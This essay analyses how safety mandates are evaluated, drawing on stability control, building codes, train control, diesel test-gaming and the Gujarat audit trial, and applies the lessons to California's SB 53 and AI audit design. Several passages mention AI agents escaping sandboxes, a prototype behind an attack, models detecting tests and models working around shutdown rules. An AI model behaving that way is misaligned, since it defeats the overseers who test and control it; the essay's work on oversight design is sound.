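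The method would exaggerate the benefit of stability control if the new version also had better tyres, or if buyers who wanted stability control were more careful drivers. The evaluators reduced the second problem by excluding models on which it was optional, since careful drivers could have been more likely to choose it.

*Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (Dang, 2007) found that ESC reduced all fatal crashes by 14 per cent for passenger cars and 28 per cent for light trucks and vans, though only the second result was statistically significant. *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (Sivinski, 2011) extended the analysis to more vehicles and more years of crashes. A later NHTSA evaluation, which allowed for travel speed and vehicle type, again found significantly fewer rollovers of the kind ESC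 should prevent.

Much of this evidence existed before the mandate. When NHTSA issued the rule in 2007, its impact analysis already described stability control as highly effective against single-vehicle loss-of-control crashes (NHTSA, 2007). Legislators and regulators seldom have the option of requiring a measure that has been tested so well.

A mandate's effect depends both on how well the device works and on how many cars would have had it without the rule. Suppose all new cars have stability control under the rule, but 80 per cent would have had it anyway because customers wanted it. The rule then adds the device to only a fifth of new cars. If the device prevents 14 per cent of fatal crashes, the rule prevents 2.8 per cent of those involving new cars (0.2 × 14).

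New cars also take years to replace old ones. NHTSA figures suggest that the share of vehicles with the device rose from about 2 per cent in 2006 to 39 per cent in 2014. At that point, a device that prevents 14 per cent of fatal crashes would have cut the total by only about 5 per cent, and a recession or a change in petrol prices could easily mask or cause a fall of that size. This is one reason NHTSA tracked rollover deaths as a share of all deaths in passenger vehicles. Rollover deaths and total deaths had both fallen in the five years to 2012, so the drop in rollover deaths alone would have been weak evidence of the technology's effect.

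### Building codes: savings compared with two different forecasts

California adopted energy codes for new houses in 1978. A year later, the state's energy commission predicted that the codes would cut energy use in typical buildings by at least 80 per cent, a forecast quoted in Levinson's 2014 working paper *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Really Save?*

Levinson (2016), in *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Save?*, the published version, looked for the savings in three ways:

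1. He compared houses built under different codes, allowing for differences between the buildings and the people living in them.
2. He examined how much more energy each house used as the weather became hotter or colder.
3. He compared the gap between old and new houses in California with the same gap in other states.

The second comparison uses the same logic as the comparison of crash types. Good insulation should save the most electricity in extreme weather. Suppose an old house uses 20 units of electricity on a mild day and a new house uses 17, and both use one more unit for each degree hotter it gets. The new house uses less electricity, but insulation is probably not the reason, because a better-insulated house would need less than one extra unit per degree.

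California's newer houses performed much like that invented one. *How much energy do building codes save?* (2016), a summary on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that houses built after 1978 may have used up to 15 per cent less electricity. But they did not use less per degree in hot weather, and their advantage over older houses was no greater than in other states. Levinson concluded that the savings fell well short of the forecast. One possible reason is a rebound effect, in which people with efficient houses run the air conditioning more, but according to the American Economic Association, survey data suggested that this was not a large factor.

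*Residential building codes do save energy*, a reply to Levinson, used hourly electricity readings from 158,112 Californian houses in 2012 and 2013. It found that houses built in 1980 to 1982 used 13 per cent less electricity for cooling than houses built in 1975 to 1977, which was close to the cooling savings engineers had projected when the codes began.

The two sides partly measured different things. If cooling accounts for a fifth of a house's electricity, a 13 per cent saving on cooling reduces total electricity use by 2.6 per cent. A researcher could easily miss a real saving of that size in data on total use, and it is far smaller than the forecast 80 per cent. The reply also compares houses built within a narrow range of dates, which makes them less likely to differ in ways unrelated to the code. Its evidence on cooling is stronger than Levinson's, but he is still right that the codes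 saved far less than 80 per cent.

*Are Building Codes Effective at Saving Energy?* (Jacobsen and Kotchen, 2013) compared Florida homes built just before and just after the state tightened its building code in 2002. The newer homes used 4 per cent less electricity and 6 per cent less natural gas, and the savings followed the pattern expected from lower use of air conditioning and heating. An earlier version of the paper (2010) estimated that the average household would recover its extra costs in 6.4 years. A 4 per cent saving can therefore be worthwhile even if it falls far short of a promised 80 per cent.

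California's codes met one official forecast but fell short of another. Because the choice of forecast can determine whether a rule is judged a success, an evaluator should find every official forecast made before the rule took effect, note exactly what each one covered, and report the results against all of them.

### Train control: reconstructing past disasters

Positive train control stops a train automatically if the driver fails to. It should prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people are working, and trains passing through a switch left in the wrong position. *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, identifies the first accident that such technology could have prevented as a 1969 collision between two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, which killed four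 people.

Serious train accidents are too rare to evaluate positive train control with the methods used for trucks and cars, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed its past investigations for accidents the technology would have prevented. NTSB (2021) counted 154 between 1969 and 2019. These accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to the magazine Trains (2021). American railways met the legal deadline for installing the technology at the end of 2020.

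This method can work well for accidents that investigators understand in detail. If a train entered a bend at twice the speed limit, a device that enforces the limit would almost certainly have prevented the derailment. Other cases are less clear, so a simple total of "preventable" accidents overstates what anyone knows. Suppose reviewers think a device had a 90 per cent chance of preventing each of 12 accidents, a 50 per cent chance for 5 others and a 10 per cent chance for 3 more:

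12 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 13.6

They should expect it to have prevented about 14 of the 20. At least two people should make these judgements separately, since almost any disaster looks easy to prevent once its cause is known.

The choice of period also matters. Railway Age's *PTC’s 50th Anniversary?* objects to counting half a century of accidents as ones the technology could have prevented, and notes that railways installed automatic signals and speed controls in the meantime. Modern train control relies on GPS, which didn't exist in 1969, so a railway would have needed something else to prevent that year's Darien collision.

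The fifty-year average may also be a poor guide to how many deaths the device will prevent in future. According to AP, an earlier version of the agency's list, which ran to May 2015, already contained 298 of the deaths. If the agency counted deaths the same way in both lists, only seven people died in preventable accidents over the next four years or so. The fifty-year average implies about 60 lives saved in a decade, but the recent rate implies fewer than 20. Neither figure is reliable, because a single accident on a crowded train could double the lower one.

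Reconstructing past accidents also can't reveal new ones that a device might cause, for example if drivers pay less attention because they trust it to stop the train. Railway deaths have not fallen to zero since the railways finished installing the system, as FreightWaves' *NTSB urges rail industry to take positive train control* reports. This doesn't count against the device, because it was meant to prevent only four kinds of accident. An evaluator would also have to reconstruct the newer accidents and check how many are of those kinds.

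### Diesel cars: passing the test and polluting on the road

The European Union limits new diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that harm the lungs. The limit fell by a factor of five between the Euro 1 and Euro 5 standards, but according to *Real-world Vehicle Emissions* (Ligterink, 2017), emissions on the road stayed roughly constant over the same period.

Cars had to pass a laboratory test with a fixed, known sequence of speeds, so manufacturers could design them to run cleanly during that sequence and less cleanly elsewhere. *Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* (2015) found that most of the cars it tested met the NOx limit of 0.08 grams per kilometre on the official cycle. But Imperial College London's *Cars under new EU rules produce 4.5x more pollution on average* reported that such cars emitted 4.5 times the limit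 on average on the road. In the United States, Volkswagen had gone further and illegally programmed its cars to recognise the test.

Judged by test results, the European vehicle-emissions rules looked like a great success, and hardly anyone had systematically checked other evidence. When the Volkswagen scandal broke in September 2015, nobody in Europe had compiled on-road emissions by manufacturer and model, according to *Road tested*, a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. Only scattered evidence existed. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, had been finding a gap between test and on-road emissions since 2012, and the ICCT's *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014) had reported measurements of 15 cars taken with portable equipment.

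Truck emissions suggest that the car test was at fault, not diesel technology. New diesel trucks did not systematically emit more on the road than in their official tests (ICCT, 2017). *Euro 6 Diesel Cars Emit NOx At Double Rate Of Modern Trucks* (CleanTechnica, 2017) reports that 24 trucks and buses averaged about 210 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, while cars averaged about 500. Trucks are far heavier than cars, so manufacturers clearly knew how to make a cleaner diesel car.

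The EU then began to test cars on the road. Researchers at TU Dresden (2025) used roadside instruments to measure the exhaust of passing cars across Europe from 2013 to 2023. They concluded that the new tests had finally brought diesel cars' emissions into line with the requirements. Other things had changed by then, including public anger and the threat of prosecution, so the new tests may not explain all of the improvement. But the roadside readings are unusually good evidence that the improvement was real, because no manufacturer could prepare a car for them.

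### When a lesson carries over to AI

A result from one of these cases, such as a 14 per cent fall in fatal crashes, is not a good reason to expect a similar effect from an AI law. Five questions help in judging how much of such a result applies to AI.

1. **How many units does the rule regulate?** With thousands of trucks or houses, an evaluator can detect small changes. With eight developers, only very large ones stand out.
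2. **How often does the harm occur?** Evaluators can count car crashes every week, but they have to reconstruct rare disasters.
3. **Does someone independent record the outcome?** A household's electricity meter gives the same reading whether or not the builder followed the code.
4. **How fast does the technology change?** A house from 1980 still resembles one from 1975. If the product changes completely within two years, an old estimate may describe something that no longer exists.
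5. **Does the rule require a known remedy or only a process?** A known remedy gives the evaluator a prediction to test. A duty to write a plan does not, because the effect depends on what each company puts in it.

Here are the answers for the five mandates, the disclosure rules from other sectors, and SB 53:

| Rule | Regulated units | Frequency of harm | Independent outcome data | Technical change | What the rule requires |
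|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck logging devices | About 540,000 truck and bus companies | High | Yes, crash records | Slow | A known device, but no proven remedy for crashes |
| Stability control | Millions of cars | High | Yes, police records | Slow | A known remedy |
| Building energy codes | Many thousands of houses | Continuous | Yes, utility meters | Slow | Known remedies of uncertain size |
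| Positive train control | Dozens of railways | Low | Yes, federal investigations | Slow | A known remedy for four kinds of accident |
| Diesel emission limits | Few manufacturers, millions of cars | Continuous | Little until road tests began | Moderate | A result in a test; the maker chooses the remedy |
| Mine safety disclosure | About 2,700 mines | High | Partly; mines report their own injuries | Slow | Disclosure |
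| Greenhouse gas reporting | Thousands of plants | Continuous | Partly; verified in Europe's trading system | Slow | Disclosure |
| Data breach notices | Most companies with customer data | High | Partly; victims' complaints | Moderate | Disclosure to the people affected |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Thousands of factories | Continuous | Partly; some air monitors | Slow | Disclosure |
| Restaurant grades | More than 20,000 restaurants | High | Yes, hospital records | Slow | Disclosure of inspectors' grades |
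| SB 53 | Roughly five to eight large developers | No known catastrophes; dozens of lesser incidents | Little, apart from victims and outside testers | Very fast | A process: write a framework, follow it, report |

No other mandate in the table matches SB 53 on all five questions. Train control comes closest on the number of companies and the rarity of the harm, but it is a fixed device for known kinds of accident. The disclosure rules are closer to what SB 53 requires, but they cover hundreds or thousands of times as many units and usually concern harms that happen every day. Disclosure reduced mine injuries by about 10 per cent, but because of these differences, that figure can't be used to predict SB 53's effect on risk.

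Lessons about method or incentives can apply across less similar settings than estimates of effect size can. Offence displacement, for example, requires only that people face strong pressure to produce and that a rule monitors one part of their conduct but not another. Having 540,000 trucking companies made the effect easier to see in the data but did not cause it.

### What survives

**Displacement probably carries over to AI.** AI developers face a pressure much like the truck driver's. Suppose a developer has to spend three more weeks assessing catastrophic risk but won't delay its release because a rival is about to launch. It has to take that time from other work, perhaps from tests for fraud, privacy or harm to vulnerable users. SB 53 could then improve what it regulates but make the product worse in other ways.

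Monitoring can also improve conduct that nobody is monitoring, instead of displacing problems into it. The University of Arkansas notes that other studies of workplace monitoring found this kind of benefit. A developer that installs better logging to detect loss of control, for example, may also detect ordinary fraud. An evaluator can test for both effects by tracking a few harms that the law does not cover and asking how many staff worked on them before and after it took effect. Some of the "current harms" indicators in the AI Safety Index could serve the same purpose as the speeding violations.

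The diesel lesson applies best to AI. Frontier developers mostly choose and run their own safety tests, much as car manufacturers effectively chose how their cars would behave in the laboratory. A model may even detect a test without anyone having programmed it to. SB 53 leaves more room for misleading test results than the diesel rules did, because it doesn't specify a test.

Diesel regulators compare emissions on the road with the legal limit, and AI evaluators could calculate a similar ratio by dividing a model's rate of safety violations in real use by its rate in tests. If a model breaks a safety rule in 1 of every 10,000 test conversations and independent reviewers find violations in 5 of every 10,000 real ones, the ratio is 5. A ratio that rises from one model to the next would suggest that developers are improving test results faster than safety. Reviewers would need a random sample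 of real conversations, with personal details removed and none selected by the developer. They would also have to account for changes in what people use the model for.

**Comparing crash types carries over to AI rules only when they require a specific safeguard.** For example, a safeguard that halts a training run as soon as an agent contacts an outside server should shorten escapes but not affect how often customers use a released model to write fraudulent emails. If escapes become much shorter and fraud stays the same, the safeguard probably works. If both improve equally, something else is more likely to be responsible.

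SB 53 as a whole doesn't support such a prediction, because one developer may respond to it with automatic shutdown, another with more staff, and a third with a better-written document. The evaluator has to find out which safeguards each company added because of the law and test them one at a time. This is slower, but it may produce evidence that other companies can use.

**Reconstructing incidents has the same limit.** With full logs, reviewers could often tell whether automatic shutdown would have stopped a particular loss of control recorded in 2026. They could not usefully ask the same about "a safety framework", because frameworks differ so much. Reviewers would also need a record of the attempted escapes that safeguards stopped, since a list of failures leaves these out.

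The results would also become outdated quickly. Investigators could apply the same concept of train control to fifty years of accidents because trains still run on tracks and are controlled by signals. But a shutdown rule that would have stopped the agents of July 2026 may not stop models that have learned to work around it, so reviewers should repeat the exercise with each generation of models.

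**Evaluators mostly can't compare forecasts with results for SB 53**, because legislators never said how much they expected risk to fall. This protects the law from an embarrassment like California's 80 per cent, but it also lets supporters call almost any improvement a success. Evaluators can hold the law only to the narrower forecasts in its history, such as the claim that reporting would catch harms before they became catastrophes.

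### Documents and devices

Most of these limits arise because evaluators often can't estimate how much a safety framework reduces risk. The effect of a technology mandate is roughly the number of additional units that adopt the technology multiplied by how well it works. Before the stability control rule existed, evaluators could already estimate how well the technology worked, so they could get a reasonable first estimate of the rule's effect by counting the additional cars that had it. A safety framework is a document that reduces risk only if it leads to a safeguard, and evaluators often know neither how likely that is nor how well the safeguard works.

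Suppose a law leads all eight large developers to publish better frameworks, but only two of them add a new safeguard as a result. If the safeguard prevents 40 per cent of escapes, and all eight would otherwise have had equally many, the law prevents 10 per cent of them. An evaluator who only counted frameworks would conclude that the law had fully succeeded, while one who only tested the safeguard would find a 40 per cent reduction at the two companies that use it. To work out the law's overall effect, an evaluator also needs to know that the other six companies added no safeguard.

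Requiring a process, as California did, can be more sensible than requiring a device when knowledge is poor and technology moves quickly, even though a process is harder to evaluate. Regulators could safely require stability control because they had years of crash data and the basic problem of a skidding car doesn't change. Nobody had comparable evidence for any safeguard against loss of control of AI when Governor Newsom signed SB 53. A law that prescribed a particular sandbox design in 2025 might have forced every developer to keep using it even if agents had learned to escape it by 2026.

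A middle option is to require a result and let companies choose how to achieve it, as emission limits do. California's agencies moved in that direction in November when they recommended baseline standards and mandatory independent testing. If legislators adopt those proposals, the diesel case will become a much closer precedent. They should remember that the first European test measured the wrong thing for two decades.

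SB 53 as it stands more closely resembles other rules that require companies to write their own safety plans, such as the hazard plans that food producers must keep. There are thousands of food plants, so evaluators can compare firms that have detailed plans with firms that have perfunctory ones and check whether the first group contaminates less food. Evaluators still could not use this evidence to predict how much SB 53 reduces the risk of a catastrophe. But it could help them estimate how often companies change their practices after being required to write a plan, which they cannot learn from device mandates.

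## Building evaluation into a rule before it takes effect

California could have made SB 53 much easier to evaluate by adding a few clauses before it took effect. Legislators could have asked developers for their 2025 incident figures, required them to name the model in every incident report, and randomly chosen which models outsiders would audit first. New York and Illinois have until 1 January 2027 to take these steps, and California can still take most of them by amending SB 53.

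### What to settle in advance

Reporting duties usually begin when a law takes effect, so a regulator has no earlier figures unless lawmakers ask for them. When developers first register in New York, the state could ask how many incidents each had in 2026 under the act's definition, and how much compute each model took to train. Developers probably kept poorer logs before anyone required reports, so the incident counts would be too low. The state should also ask how closely each developer monitored its models that year.

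Lawmakers should publish in advance what result would count as failure, and have someone other than the regulator judge whether the rule has failed. The American truck-safety agency evaluated its own logging rule by measuring compliance and inferring from that that the roads were safer. SB 53 has no criterion for failure and doesn't require anyone to evaluate the law as a whole.

Definitions have to stay the same for long enough to show a trend, but a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the Department of Technology, from 1 January 2027, to advise every year on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. But the yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and that definition kept the attack on Hugging Face out of the state's reports. SB 53 also doesn't require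 a *bridge*, a period in which officials count under both the old definition and the new one.

Suppose developers report 12 incidents in 2028. Legislators then raise the threshold to 10^27 operations, and developers report 5 in 2029. Incidents could have become more common despite this drop. If developers had kept reporting under the old threshold for one more year, officials might have counted 14.

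Each model also needs a permanent code that appears on its compute record, safety reports, audits and incident reports. Without one, an evaluator can't easily check whether a developer applied the safeguards in its framework to a model that later escaped. SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not the model's name or training compute. Internal prototypes need codes too, since one of them was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

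Under SB 53, the reports that California receives are exempt from public-records requests, and the bill text posted by the law firm Sidley extends this exemption to employees' disclosures. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but a better law would let vetted researchers analyse the full records on the state's own computers and have officials check the results for secrets before publication.

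Finally, the records have to remain available even if the law ends. Nobody outside the US government knows what happened to the answers that companies gave under Executive Order 14110. SB 53 makes developers keep for five years any information they redact from published documents, but this duty doesn't cover their incident logs and might end if legislators repealed the law or a federal law overrode it. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep unredacted audit reports until five years after a model's use ended, according to the California Legislature. A new law could go further by stating that its retention duties continue after repeal and by placing copies of the records in the state archives.

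California could also lose data without any repeal. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services approve a federal reporting rule as equivalent, and developers can then comply with that rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to send reports to California. If three of eight developers switched, the number of reports the state receives might fall by a third or more with no change in safety. The office should approve a federal rule only if California still gets the data.

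### When the reviews fall due

The main dates for evaluators are:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | California's first annual incident report and first review of SB 53's definitions; New York's and Illinois's laws take effect |
| 1 May 2027 | California's criteria for independent verification organisations |
| 1 December 2027 | California's registry of AI auditors |
| 2028 | Illinois's audits begin |
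| August 2028 | First EU reports on how the AI Act is supervised (date set in 2024) |
| August 2029 | First evaluation of the whole AI Act (date set in 2024) |

The official calendar, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists an incident report every January with no end date. The statute is much less specific about what these anonymised summaries must contain, so the responsible office could publish a single number. A table in the same format every year would be more useful, with incidents sorted by type, by the quarter in which they happened and by how long developers took to notice them.

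New York should record why any company leaves its register of covered developers. New York also has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California, so a developer could report an incident to New York within 72 hours and to California 12 days later. If both states used the same codes, officials could tell that the two reports described one incident.

Illinois will start requiring audits a year after the rest of its law takes effect, so evaluators can compare 2027, when audits aren't yet required, with later years. This works only if developers document 2027 in the same way as the later years. Even good results would show only that developers follow their own policies.

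The EU has the most elaborate review clause, Article 112 of the AI Act. In the version adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to evaluate the act's supervision system by August 2028, and the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The 2028 reports must pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the penalties imposed, the technical standards adopted and the number of companies entering the market, none of which would show whether the largest models had become less dangerous.

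European legislators also changed the law three years before its first full evaluation was due. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The Commission will need a record of which duties applied in which months, or it may attribute effects of the amendments to the original act.

### Why random assignment is the strongest design

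Random assignment is the best way to create a fair comparison group, which good records alone do not provide. If a lottery decides which companies are inspected, those chosen will on average start out as safe as the rest, and the evaluator can calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Workplace-safety inspectors normally go where there has been an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, and their injuries often fall afterwards simply because an unusually bad period has ended. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which covers federal workplace-safety inspections, ordinary comparison studies can be highly inaccurate for this kind of reason.

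Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The decline appeared to last at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

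The team took its injury figures from workers' compensation claims, not from the logs employers must keep for inspectors. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal agency fined a few of them for poor records. An AI auditor who makes a developer improve its monitoring would have the same effect on incident reports.

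The study found no detectable harm to employment, pay or sales, but it couldn't rule out some harm. The 95 per cent range for sales ran from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent. Levine also points out that the study covered only single-site firms in hazardous industries, and that it could not measure how the threat of inspection affected firms that were never inspected.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

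A trial in India tested the question that matters most for AI audits, whether it makes a difference who chooses and pays the auditor.

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to be audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

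Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
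3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also checked some of the other plants towards the end of the trial, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much pollution typically varies between plants). The dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties,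 made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came largely from better incentives rather than better auditors. Plants under the new system were no more likely to file an audit, so an evaluator who only counted filings would have concluded that the reform had no effect.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a plant could easily bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the figures. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, but developers and factories have the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

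### California's audit proposals

The two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026 resemble Gujarat's old system. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or accept audits where they have a serious conflict of interest, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. A second, voluntary tier is for certified "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought forward the deadlines for setting up both tiers.

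Neither law requires audits, and a developer that wants one can choose its auditor. An audit may also help a developer's defence if someone sues it over harm from a model, which gives it another reason to look for a lenient auditor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both laws, said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)).

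Voluntary audits will also be hard to evaluate, because safer companies are probably more willing to have them. Levine describes the same problem with a voluntary federal workplace-safety programme. Its members have low injury rates, but a company must have a low rate to join and to stay.

In November, OpenAI gave access to its internal systems to four outside organisations it had chosen: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements and that it expected to deepen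 them.

California's November report comes closest to the Gujarat reform. It recommends licensing auditors and considering whether officials should assign evaluations to them, CalMatters reports. The state would also require independent testing at every stage of a model's development, according to the Governor of California.

Assigning auditors is only one part of what worked in Gujarat. An assigned auditor whom the developer still pays may hope for other work from the same company. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to design AI audits, cited the Gujarat trial as evidence for paying auditors this way. California's report instead proposes a surcharge on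 audit fees to fund public computing. If the state adds a surcharge, it would do better to spend the money on rechecking the audits.

Rechecking may be easier for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second team can repeat a test on an identical saved copy of a model. The team can't repeat an interview with an engineer as exactly, so rechecks would cover only part of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading developers, recommends that an auditor's pay not depend on the result. The Gujarat bonuses fit this recommendation because they rewarded auditors for matching the recheck figures, whether or not the plant passed.

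### A trial for AI audits

If officials assign auditors by expertise or rotation, evaluators will again have to guess how the groups differed. Choosing by lottery among auditors who are qualified and have no conflict of interest would cost no more and would give a fair comparison.

Suppose eight developers each release four covered models a year for two years, for a total of 64. A lottery selects half of each developer's models for review by an auditor assigned by the state and paid from a common pool. The developer chooses and pays the auditor for the rest. A separate team repeats the main safeguard tests on every model without knowing who appointed the auditor. The outcome is the share of audits that report a safeguard as working when the team finds that it fails.

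If the effect were as large as in Gujarat, false passes would fall from 29 per cent to about 6 per cent, or from roughly 9 audits in 32 to 2. The trial would then have about a two-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the reform only halved the rate, the chance would be about one in four. The second team would also have to recheck nearly every audit, because rechecking 20 per cent, as in Gujarat, would cover only about 13 models.

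This design can show whether auditors report more truthfully, but it can't reliably show whether developers behave more safely. If an auditor finds a weak safeguard in one model, the developer will probably fix it in its other models, including those in the comparison group. To measure changes in conduct, the state would have to randomise whole companies rather than individual models. Four companies could get an in-depth audit in the first year and the other four in the second.

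There are 70 ways to choose four companies out of eight, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. The result would be significant only if the four companies audited early made nearly all of the largest improvements. The comparison would also last only a year, because every company would have been audited by then.

Incident counts would be even less informative. If the comparison group had 40 incidents, the trial could reliably detect only a fall of about 55 per cent or more. To detect a fall of 9.4 per cent, which was the effect of the Cal/OSHA inspections on injuries, the trial would need more than 3,000 incidents across both groups, even if the incidents were independent.

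A small trial would still be worth running. Its estimate of the effect would be imprecise, but developers could not bias it by choosing lenient auditors. The state could keep the same design for several years and combine the results, and Illinois could use the design when its audits begin in 2028. Officials should publish the plan and the main outcome they will measure before the first lottery, or they may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good.

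### Objections to a trial

A lottery would deliberately leave some models with less scrutiny than others, which is hard to defend if one of them causes harm. But some models will have to wait in any case, because there aren't enough qualified auditors to examine every model in depth at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in the companies they might audit. A lottery is at least as fair as letting developers or officials pick which models wait.

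To limit the danger, the state should also give every model the scrutiny that the law requires, and use the lottery to determine only who appoints the auditor, how deep the audit goes or when it happens. Any model that shows signs of serious danger should get a full audit immediately, whatever its lottery result. The evaluator should still analyze that model in its original group, because moving the most dangerous models into the in-depth group would make in-depth audits look harmful.

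Secrecy limits what evaluators can publish more than what they can examine. A result such as "2 false passes in 32 audits against 9 in 32" does not help a hacker or a competitor. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, offer a partial model for handling the full reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

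Other terms would not suit a state trial. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In a compulsory audit, a state official should settle disputes over what can be published, and the regulator should see the unredacted findings, as California's November report proposes, according to UA.News.

The staff time needed depends mostly on how deep the audits go. Apollo's assessment uses six people for four months, or two person-years. Doing the same for all 64 models would take 128 person-years, probably more than such a small field could spare. If a basic audit took three person-months and a recheck one, the whole trial would need about 21 person-years over two years. But a basic audit may miss the most important problems. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio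 that organisations tend to do the minimum when they get an assessment only to satisfy a law. This is a good reason to randomise depth as well, so that legislators can see whether longer audits find enough extra faults to justify the added staff time.

If the state is already going to require audits, evaluating them adds only the cost of the rechecks and the analysis. The analysis in the Cal/OSHA study was cheap because the agency had already chosen workplaces at random and insurers had already recorded the injuries. California could get the same advantage by writing random selection and record-keeping into its audit law before audits begin.
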